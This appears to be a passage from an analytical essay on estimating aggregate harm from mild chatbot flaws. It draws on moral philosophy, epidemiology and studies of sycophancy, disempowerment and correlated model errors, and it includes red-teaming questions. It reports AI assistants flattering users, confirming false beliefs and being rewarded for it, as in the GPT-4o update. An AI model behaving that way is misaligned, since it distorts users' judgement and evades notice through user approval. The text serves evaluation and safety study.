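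Estimating exposure also requires company data. Outsiders must rely on published totals or on volunteers like those in the Rutgers panel, who may not ask the same things as other users. The logs can't be used to estimate the next factor because, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge, they contain queries but not outcomes.

Measuring uptake requires an experiment on people. Chen and colleagues linked chatbot logs to hospital records, and a similar study could measure delay if it offered the chatbot before patients booked appointments. Their results suggest that 5% may be too low an estimate of uptake. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so an effect of 4.6 points across all of them implies about 27 points among the users. But these patients chose to use it, and their doctors shared in the decision to prescribe. Advice to delay a visit may affect someone deciding alone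 quite differently.

Harm per uptake needs clinical research, but a randomised trial of the reply itself would not be feasible. If 0.1% of patients given sound advice had a serious outcome, then with an uptake of 5% and an added risk of 0.1%, the rate among patients given the fortnight reply would be 0.105%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6.4 million people in each group, more in total than the 10 million conversations the example assumes for a year. An ethics committee would also be unlikely to approve giving patients advice known to be wrong. Researchers would instead have to compare patients who waited for different lengths of time, as in the studies of cancer delay.

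The last factor, the risk of waiting, is likely to be the least certain. If it may be wrong by a factor of ten and the other three numbers by a factor of three, the 95% range for the total is about 0.5 to 200. Knowing the failure rate exactly would narrow that range only to about 0.6 to 160. Knowing exposure and uptake exactly as well would still leave a range of 1 to 100.

A day's testing can show much more precisely how far a correction reduces the harm. If the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2% on a realistic mix of prompts, expected total harm falls by 90%, whether the starting figure was 1 or 90, because the other factors cancel when the new estimate is divided by the old one. This holds only if the remaining failures affect the same kinds of patients as before. If the correction works for people with trivial complaints but the seriously ill still get the fortnight reply, the failure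 rate will drop but the harm will hardly change.

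## When small harms add up to a large one

The worked estimate ended with ten serious outcomes a year and left out the minor losses of the other 9,990 people who waited. The fourth premise of the argument from scale is that all such harms add up to a single total. That premise is much easier to defend for the ten serious outcomes than for the 9,990 minor losses.

Serious harms can be added up by counting the people who died or were disabled. Trivial losses are different. If a needless paragraph in a reply takes each of a million readers one minute to read, together they lose 694 days, but no one loses more than a minute. If the reply instead gave each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying, about one of them would die. Both flaws do next to nothing to the average user, so a tester who looks only at averages could mistake one for the other.

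### A small chance of serious harm

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose studied the same problem in heart disease. In *Strategy of prevention*, Rose (1981) called it the "prevention paradox", in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. It arises because many people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of the people who follow the advice to wait a fortnight have a heart condition, and waiting seriously harms one in 100 of them. Another million have no such condition, and waiting seriously harms one in 10,000 of them. The risk is 100 times as high for people with a heart condition, but 100 of the 110 people seriously harmed don't have one.

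A developer could make the model give more urgent advice whenever a user mentions a heart condition, which would prevent at most those 10 cases. Correcting the date for everybody could prevent all 110, although 999,900 of the low-risk people would have come to no serious harm anyway and would notice no benefit. If the heart patients' risk were 20% instead of 1%, they would account for 200 of 300 cases, and the special warning could prevent most of the harm. The better approach therefore depends on how concentrated the risk is. In *Preventing coronary heart disease*, Jackson, Lynch and Harper (2006) ask whether Rose's preference for measures aimed at everyone still holds, and discuss a Canadian comparison between lowering the whole population's cholesterol by 2% and giving statins to people at high risk.

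Harm that reaches everyone can also be hard to detect. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, gives the example of Scotland, where everyone's water is soft. Researchers cannot tell whether soft water is bad for Scots by comparing sick Scots with healthy ones, so they have to look at regions with harder water. Likewise, if every patient with the symptom got the same reply from the same model, a hospital that compared harmed patients with unharmed ones would find only what made some more vulnerable. To detect the effect of the reply, it would need patients who had asked a different model or none.

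A factor can also cause nearly all cases of a disease while explaining very little about which individuals get it. Marmot reports in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that 95% of lung cancer deaths among British civil servants were in smokers. Yet age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation in these deaths between individuals, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer.

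The ten deaths in the worked estimate may seem less real because nobody could name the patients. Norcross (1997) answers this well in *Comparing Harms* with the example of a dictator who decides to spare one of two condemned prisoners and lets a truly random computer choose which. His deputy unplugs the computer, and both prisoners die. There is no fact about which prisoner would have lived, but the deputy still caused one extra death.

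Ignoring a risk because it is tiny for each user would also be a mistake. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers nuclear engineers who ignore every one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. With many reactors, each containing many components that could fail on any given day, the engineers would soon have run that risk a million times. Parfit argues that nobody should ignore a small chance when the stakes are very high or when people will take it very many times. A popular chatbot's mild flaws meet the second condition.

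The one-in-20,000 risk is an average over people whose prospects differ greatly. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* examines whether a doctor can measure an individual's risk as they measure blood pressure. Some people would still say that each user has only a trivial complaint, since many would accept a one-in-20,000 risk for a little convenience. But for someone with an undiagnosed tumour, waiting was much more dangerous than the average suggests, although the patient didn't know it and the model had no information to show it.

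### A certain but trivial harm

Parfit also invented the best-known example of harms too small to feel. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers turns a switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel any single turn's effect, but ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet none of these "Harmless Torturers" has made anybody's pain noticeably worse.

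Parfit thinks that each torturer acts just as wrongly as in the old days, and considers two explanations. One is that each torturer adds a little suffering to a thousand people, which makes a large total. This assumes that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. The other is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that together inflicts severe pain. Parfit prefers to rely on the group explanation because fewer people would dispute it.

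He does believe in unnoticeable harms, though, and has an argument for them. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among a thousand men in agonies of thirst. Once the cart holds a hundred pints, another pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint more, which he cannot notice. Now assume:

1. Pain cannot become less bad unless the sufferer could notice the difference.
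2. If pain is at least as bad in one outcome as in a second, and at least as bad in the second as in a third, it is at least as bad in the first as in the third.

The first assumption implies that none of the pints from the 101st to the thousandth relieves anybody. The second then implies that a man who drinks a whole pint is no better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false. Parfit rejects the first, arguing that people make small mistakes about their own experiences and so could miss a slight change in how much a pain bothers them.

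The Harmless Torturers are a poor model for the million readers who each lose a minute, because each victim of the torturers receives a thousand small increments of pain, whereas each reader receives only one small harm. Parfit's commuters are closer to the torturers' case, since each commuter also suffers many small harms. Someone who drives instead of taking the bus may delay a thousand others by two seconds each, and everyone arrives late because they all delay one another.

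The readers' situation is closer to another of Parfit's cases, the "Single Torturer". Only one torturer comes to work, on a day when the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and he turns each switch once. If the sum of tiny harms makes the Harmless Torturers' acts wrong, his act must be equally wrong. Parfit is inclined to think it is wrong, but says that many people he knows disagree. Opinion is therefore most divided on the example that best fits one trivial flaw spread across many users. The Harmless Torturers example is relevant when small harms build up in one user.

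A cause that nobody notices can still do serious harm. Parfit points out that a dose of radiation nobody felt may give someone cancer years later. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, discusses Parfit's argument in connection with the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, after which many people suffered slight, allegedly imperceptible effects. If a few of those people later fell seriously ill because of their exposure, we could count their illnesses without any theory about adding up trivial harms.

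Parfit's discussion of groups also complicates the use of a baseline. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Since he would have died without either one of the shots, subtracting the baseline makes neither shooter responsible for his death. Parfit concludes that people can act wrongly by taking part in a harm they cause jointly, even if none of them makes a difference alone. If a chatbot and a popular health website both recommend waiting a fortnight, and patients consult both, each company can truthfully claim that its users would have waited anyway. A correction by one company alone would achieve little, as the baseline implies, but that does not excuse either company.

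### Harms that begin at a threshold

Some small contributions have no effect until there are enough of them. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), imagines a shop that orders 25 more chickens whenever it has sold 25. Most purchases make no difference, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. For a customer who doesn't know how many the shop has sold, buying a chicken therefore causes, on average, 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken to be ordered.

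Kagan argues that the Harmless Torturers work in the same way. A victim who reports no pain at the start and agony at the end must change his answer somewhere, so some press of a button makes a difference. Each torturer risks being the one who presses it. Julia Nefsky, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), replies that Kagan has not ruled out a series in which no single step matters. "Severe pain" may be vague, as "heap" is, with no definite point at which it starts to apply. If Nefsky is right, we cannot always explain why the torturers act wrongly by pointing to what each might have triggered.

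For a chatbot, the more practical difficulty is that the average can be wrong even where the threshold is sharp. Suppose the developer corrects the fortnight reply so crudely that the model tells everyone to go to a clinic immediately, and a clinic has to put on an extra session for every 20 additional patients. Each patient then adds a twentieth of a session on average. But if a clinic has twelve empty places every day and the chatbot sends it three people, it needs no extra session. Across thousands of clinics, some will be nearly full and others half empty, so the average becomes a better guide. It is still misleading if almost all of them have room to spare, or if the chatbot's patients all arrive in the same week of a flu epidemic.

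### Whether many trivial harms can outweigh a serious one

Correcting the reply may slightly inconvenience many people. If telling everyone to see a doctor would save one life but waste a morning for a million healthy users, a developer has to decide whether to weigh those mornings against the life.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon once held that such losses should not be added up. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes his example. In the transmitter room of a television station, equipment has crushed Jones's hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has another hour to run, and his injury will not get worse in the meantime. Scanlon concluded that Jones should be rescued at once, however many people were watching. Bertram doubts that most people share the conviction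 behind this answer.

Scanlon's reason came from contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He compared objections one person at a time, without adding them together. No single viewer's objection to missing part of a match is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to the shocks, even if there are a million viewers.

A complete ban on adding up harms across people has consequences that are hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a choice, based on an example of Parfit's, between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years less a day. If objections are compared one person at a time, the single person has the stronger objection because they would suffer a day longer, so the million must suffer.

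Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now calls the ban on adding up different people's reasons a mistake. If a rescuer can reach either one swimmer or five, the lone swimmer must consider the reasons of all five. One of those reasons counterbalances his own, and the other four make it unreasonable for him to object to the rescue of the five. This works only for harms of the same kind. To weigh deaths against wasted mornings, we would need to know how many mornings counterbalance a death, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of how to make such comparisons. He also argues that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision, so one could still say that a wish to watch football is irrelevant to whether to leave a man in agony.

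Norcross holds that enough trivial harms can outweigh a death, and argues for it in steps:

1. Some number of mutilations is worse than one death.
2. Some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches.
3. When one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.
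4. Therefore some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

One could reject the first premise by arguing that death is unlike any injury, so no number of injuries could outweigh it. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Drawing the line between two injuries instead looks no better, because the two would be almost equally bad, yet no number of the lesser one could outweigh a single case of the greater.

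The second premise needs more support than it gets. The chain of injuries has to reach headaches in a finite number of steps, and having a lesser injury below each one doesn't guarantee that. If the injuries had severities of 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, with each step half the size of the last, the chain would never get below 1. Norcross names plausible steps near the bottom but leaves the reader to fill in most of the chain.

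Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" example challenges the third premise, transitivity. A man wears a device that causes pain and has 1,001 settings, and he gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he keeps turning it up, but at the top setting he would return all the money to be back at zero. If each step were an improvement, a series of improvements would have left him worse off. Norcross replies that the steps cannot all be harmless. The man is silent at zero and screaming at the top setting, so some steps must make an objective difference, whether or not he can feel it.

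To make the conclusion easier to accept, Norcross points out that the United States doesn't impose a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour, although one would save many lives, and that most people think this is permissible for convenience. He then tests eight possible differences between this and killing someone to cure headaches. One is that drivers accept the risk, but children and people who die from exhaust fumes never chose it. Another is that killing may be worse than letting die. If it is a hundred times worse, a hundred times as many headaches would make up for that. If it is infinitely worse, killing one person would be worse than letting everyone die.

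The speed limit is a fair comparison for the developer, who also has to decide how much inconvenience to impose on many people to save a few. It is weaker support for the headache argument, because faster roads also carry food and ambulances. Norcross answers those who conclude that the limit should be 50 by arguing that the same reasoning would apply to 40, to 30 and eventually to a ban on private cars, which very few people would support.

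A second argument, from Norcross (1998) in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, connects trivial harms with small risks. Norcross claims that it is better for one person to die than for five million people to each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. He also claims that it is better for them to each run this risk than to each have a moderate headache for 24 hours. By transitivity, he concludes that one death is better than five million such headaches.

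The claim about headaches is the most questionable part of the argument. Many people would choose for themselves to accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a day's headache. But if five million people run that risk independently, about five can be expected to die, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1%. Someone who thinks that no number of headaches outweighs a death will reject the claim because of those five deaths, while someone who considers only what is in each person's interest beforehand will accept it. The argument therefore does little to persuade people who already judge policies by their victims.

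Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, defends an intermediate view on which numbers count when lives compete with lives, but not when headaches compete with a life. John Taurek's position is far more extreme. He denies even that five people's headaches are worse than a sixth person's, as Munoz (2022) explains in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*.

Reviewers can rate the fortnight reply without settling this disagreement. They can report its ten serious outcomes and 9,990 minor ones separately, instead of converting both into points on a single scale. On all these views except Taurek's, ten serious outcomes are worse than one. Reviewers can also use numbers to choose between two versions of a model that cause only minor delays, one to 9,990 people and the other to 5,000. The result depends on which philosopher is right only when minor harms must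 be weighed against serious ones.

### Very small average effects

Philosophers can stipulate how much each person suffers, but researchers who study real people usually measure an average, and a tiny average doesn't show how any particular person was affected.

In 2014 Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, an experimental study of 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed one group fewer of their friends' positive posts and another group fewer of the negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The journal later published an expression of concern about the lack of informed consent.

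The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. If the word counts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user from the affected group would have had about a 50.6% chance of being less positive than a randomly chosen user from the control group. The smallest effect was 0.001 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that even this effect mattered at scale, calculating that in early 2013 it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in status updates.

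The experiment counted words expressing emotion and didn't measure mood directly, so it doesn't show that anyone was worse off. A person can write one fewer cheerful word per thousand without feeling any sadder. The average also fits different patterns of harm. Among a million people, an average shift of 0.001 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that 1,000 people moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't move at all. In the second case, we could worry about those 1,000 people without needing a theory of trivial harms.

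Even a small, uniform shift can matter if harm begins at a threshold. On a bell curve, about 2.28% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone moves up by 0.02 standard deviations, the share rises to about 2.39%, or 1,100 more people in every million. Those people are harmed if something bad happens at that level, such as a blood vessel bursting. But if the level is only the score at which a questionnaire labels somebody "distressed", the shift has done little harm, because the newly labelled people feel almost the same as before.

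Psychologists disagree about how much weight small effects deserve. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022), in *Small Effects*, argue that most behaviour has many causes, so each usually has a small effect, and that journals which insist on large effects encourage exaggerated findings. They add that small effects can have substantial consequences at scale and over time. Anvari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, accept that small effects can matter but argue that scale alone is not enough to show that they do. They point out that an effect measured in a study may fade, meet an opposing influence or provoke resistance in everyday life. They therefore argue that researchers who claim an effect matters should explain which processes would amplify or counteract it, so that others can check the claim.

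Anvari and colleagues have the stronger case, because multiplying a small effect by a million users assumes that the effect holds outside the study, which is usually the point in doubt. Their demand for evidence applies equally to anyone who dismisses a small effect. A developer who expects patients to ignore the fortnight reply, or to get a second opinion, also needs evidence.

### Questions for a red teamer

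Before multiplying a mild flaw by the number of users, a tester can ask how long the harm lasts. If 10,000 people worry for two weeks, the total is 140,000 days of worry, but if each stops after an hour, it is about 417 days. A delay in seeing a doctor matters less if worsening symptoms or a relative's advice soon send the patient there anyway, and more if the illness does permanent damage before it causes any pain.

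The tester should also check whether errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model sends 1,000 people to the doctor a week late and another 1,000 a week early. The average error is zero, and the clinics' total workload hardly changes, but the early visits don't help the patients who went late. Errors can cancel when they act on something shared, such as a queue or an election result, but not when they harm separate people. The record should show late and early visits separately, even if someone later compares total effects to choose between two versions of the model.

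There may also be a threshold beyond which delay becomes harmful, either for a patient or for a service that patients share. If so, the average delay is a poor summary of the harm, because ten patients who each wait one extra day may all be fine, while one patient who waits ten extra days misses the chance of treatment. Doctors can estimate when delay becomes dangerous for a given illness, and the tester can count how many replies recommend waiting longer than that.

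Finally, it matters who bears the harm. A minute lost by each of a million readers is easier to justify when the same readers benefit from the reply. The same total would be harder to defend if it fell on a few hundred people, particularly if they were already ill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit suggested that people have stronger claims the worse off they are, which would count against a flaw that mostly affects the sickest. Testers can check for this by varying the imaginary patient's age, illness and fluency and reporting the rate of late dates for each group.

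## Harms that no single conversation shows

The formula for expected total harm multiplies the effect of one flawed reply on one user by the number of users affected. It can miss harm that builds up in one person over many conversations, the consequences of everyone receiving the same error, and changes in what a whole population believes or does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a user can receive 20 flattering replies without harm, but that anyone who gets more stops asking friends for a second opinion. A million such replies harm nobody if a million users get one each, but if 20,000 users get 50 each, all 20,000 are harmed. A tester who measured the effect of a single reply would put the total harm at zero in both cases. Adding up the effects of single replies can also overstate the harm, if each effect fades before the next conversation or a sound reply undoes an earlier bad one.

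### Harm that builds up in one user

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of "situational disempowerment", in which people hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

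A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a minor factual error counts as mild and confirming a delusion as severe. The larger model also looked for conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a user's personal crisis or emotional attachment to the AI.

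Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

That projection assumes another chatbot would have the same rate as Claude, but the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment. The share was about 5% for health and wellness and 8% for relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people used less for programming and more for personal advice would probably have a higher overall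 rate.

The rating model's mistakes add more uncertainty than the sample size does. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can turn moderate into severe. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first model also wrongly discarded about a tenth of the conversations that it should have kept.

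### Potential and actual harm

A conversation has potential for reality distortion if it could lead the user to a false belief, whether or not the user adopts it. To find actual harm, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted, then regretted it and said the words did not sound like them.

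The researchers think these figures are likely lower bounds, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so. Most of those who adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation, so they saw nothing to regret. But false alarms could inflate the figures, and researchers cannot tell from a transcript what the user would have believed without the AI. In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, users most often sought confirmation of a belief and then built on it, and some may have held that belief for years before the conversation.

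Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so someone who returned every evening for a week could appear as seven unrelated cases. The study therefore cannot show harm building up from one conversation to the next. It does show reality distortion growing within conversations, some of which ran to more than a hundred exchanges. This happened in most conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and a reviewer who read only one reply could easily miss it.

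In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They gave one much less often to conversations in which they had acted against their own values. User ratings may therefore be a poor way to detect harm until it becomes obvious to the users themselves.

### Why OpenAI released the flattering update

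Users' approval contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. In training, developers use reward signals to make a model's better replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

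OpenAI released the update because its evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked it, although some expert testers felt something was off. The company judged what those users liked from their ratings, which replies they preferred and how much they used the product. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

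The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction to a reply, not the effect of weeks of flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions evolve. But the flattery was visible in single conversations, so a test designed to find it could have caught it before release. The episode is good evidence that approval ratings can favour a harmful habit, but weak evidence that harm builds up over time, because the update was in general use for only a few days and OpenAI's account does not estimate how many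 people it harmed.

### Lessons from social media

In October 2026, Li, Jiang and Liu made a fuller case for testing long-term use in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They argue that safety work suffers from "trajectory neglect", meaning that it concentrates on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimates harms that depend on a history of use.

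One example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep giving them, until the user finds it harder to consider others.

Social media research offers some evidence of this kind of feedback. People choose what to read partly according to their views, and what they read can change those views. In one study, users who received approval for posts expressing moral outrage became more likely to express outrage later. Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots could create a tighter feedback loop than social media feeds do. A chatbot can write a new argument in response to each objection, while a feed mostly selects and orders existing posts. Users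 also tell chatbots their fears in words, and a chatbot may remember those fears in later conversations about other subjects.

Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis and present no new data. The social media evidence is mixed. The outrage study measured what people expressed, which may differ from how angry they felt. Another study found that the link between social media use and teenagers' well-being was positive for some, negative for others and small or absent for the rest. Cause is also hard to establish, because someone who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because they are isolated. The argument gives good reason not to conclude from tests of single replies that long-term use is safe, but it does not show that it is harmful.

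Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People tended to prefer friends and family to the AI for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. The flattering group also reported being less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 points against 5.70. The researchers detected no difference in the time participants spent with other people.

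These effects are small. A randomly chosen person from the flattering group had about a 56% chance of being less satisfied than one from the neutral group, where 50% would mean no difference. The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and then persisted, so it is only weak evidence that harm builds up. People did feel more understood by the AI over the three weeks, even though the software did not retain earlier conversations. Users of the flattering AI also reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. If real patients respond in the same way, a flattering tone could lead more of them to follow the fortnight reply, even if its medical content stayed the same.

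### Counting users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what percentage of users show possible signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these percentages into numbers of people by assuming 800 million weekly users.

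| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding these rows together would count some users more than once. OpenAI acknowledges that the figures are also sensitive to false alarms.

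The counts do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Some people may turn to it because they are already in crisis, and it may help some of them and harm others. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without it. In the formula, the counts describe exposure, the number of situations in which a bad reply could do harm. OpenAI also reports that an update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in these situations by 65–80%. It does not give the rate in ordinary use before or after the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many users still got a poor reply.

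Weekly figures also don't show how often the same people are counted again. If the same 560,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for a year would be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. Harm that builds up over many conversations is a much greater concern in the first case, but the published figures are consistent with both.

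### When everyone gets the same error

Suppose 1,000 people with the symptom each ask a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 10% chance of recommending too long a wait. The number who get bad advice will almost always be between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 instead ask the same model, and there is a 10% chance that it learned to recommend too long a wait, either everyone gets bad advice or nobody does. The expected number is 100 in both cases, so the formula gives the same total. But a clinic that could cope with 130 patients arriving late might not cope with 1,000.

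Independent errors also partly cancel when people compare advice. If three doctors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Asking one model three times doesn't reduce the error this way if the model has learned the wrong interval.

The same applies to estimates that people average, such as the number of days a symptom can safely wait. If *n* advisers' errors each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

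σ²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Averaging 100 advisers' estimates reduces the typical error to a tenth of one adviser's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error never falls below about 71% of one adviser's, however many estimates are averaged. Doctors' errors are not fully independent either, since many doctors learn from the same textbooks.

Asking a different company's model is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from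 different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

The comparison with random choice exaggerates how much the models have in common, because even independent advisers would tend to choose the more tempting wrong answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in a study of 38 models by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each mistake was. Pairs of models still shared more errors than expected by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the maximum possible, pairs whose writing was most alike in structure scored 0.167 on average, and the least alike scored 0.086. Choosing models that write differently may help, but it does not make their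 errors independent.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

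These studies used exam questions, so they do not show how often chatbots give patients the same bad advice about timing. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health test described earlier, the six models' only failures on the original emergency prompts came from one asthma case, which is a small warning sign. A patient who checked one model's answer against another's might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

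One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction can reach everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the flattering update, and the company restored the old version for all of them in about a day. Nobody could correct a mistaken habit among thousands of doctors that quickly. But the company has to notice the error first, which is harder when everyone is exposed to it, as with Scotland's soft water.

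### Changes in shared beliefs and habits

If a chatbot tells enough people that the symptom can wait two weeks, some will repeat it to relatives or online, and people who have never used the chatbot may wait too. The formula leaves them out because it counts only conversations. Suppose each person who believes the advice convinces 0.2 other people on average, and those people do the same. The total number who believe it is then 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, times the number who accepted it from the chatbot.

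A widespread belief can also hide the harm from researchers. They measure whether people act on the flawed reply by comparing users who got it with people who did not. Once everyone believes the symptom can wait a fortnight, people in both groups will wait, and the reply will appear to have no effect.

Some researchers worry that people who rely on the same few models will come to think more alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarities of 71–82% between different models' replies to open-ended questions, measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts' meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to the same question will look similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20–32% of pairs of replies with different ideas exceeded the original paper's threshold for convergence.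 The original paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real.

Comparing models with people who answered the same questions is a better test. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 models in 13 languages in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. Average similarity, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, was 0.857 between repeated replies from one model, 0.750 between replies from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Most questions had only about three human answers, but the models' replies were also more alike than the people's answers when the researchers compared overlapping strings of letters.

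Davey and colleagues argue that similar replies from models could make people think more alike, because most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. They measured how varied the models' replies were, but not what readers came to believe. People may ignore much of what a model writes or choose different parts of it. Similar replies are also desirable when a question has one right answer, as a question about an urgent symptom often does.

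Changes in habit could matter as much as changes in belief. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and family can push back when an AI distorts someone's judgement. If many people consulted friends and family less, they might accept more flawed replies that a relative would once have challenged. The three-week experiment found a small shift in how inclined people were to seek advice from an AI, but this does not show that families discuss symptoms less.

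### Studies that could detect these harms

Replaying past conversations with a new model cannot detect any of these harms, because nobody receives the new replies. Researchers have to follow people over time, with a comparison group to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in people's lives.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) shows why a control group matters. Researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to Flourish, a well-being app, and followed everyone over a semester. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among those with access. Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed the entire fall to the app. They also analysed everyone by assigned group, however much they used the app, so that the result would not be distorted if people who disliked the app or felt worse stopped using it. Flourish was designed to improve well-being, so its benefits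 may not extend to general chatbots.

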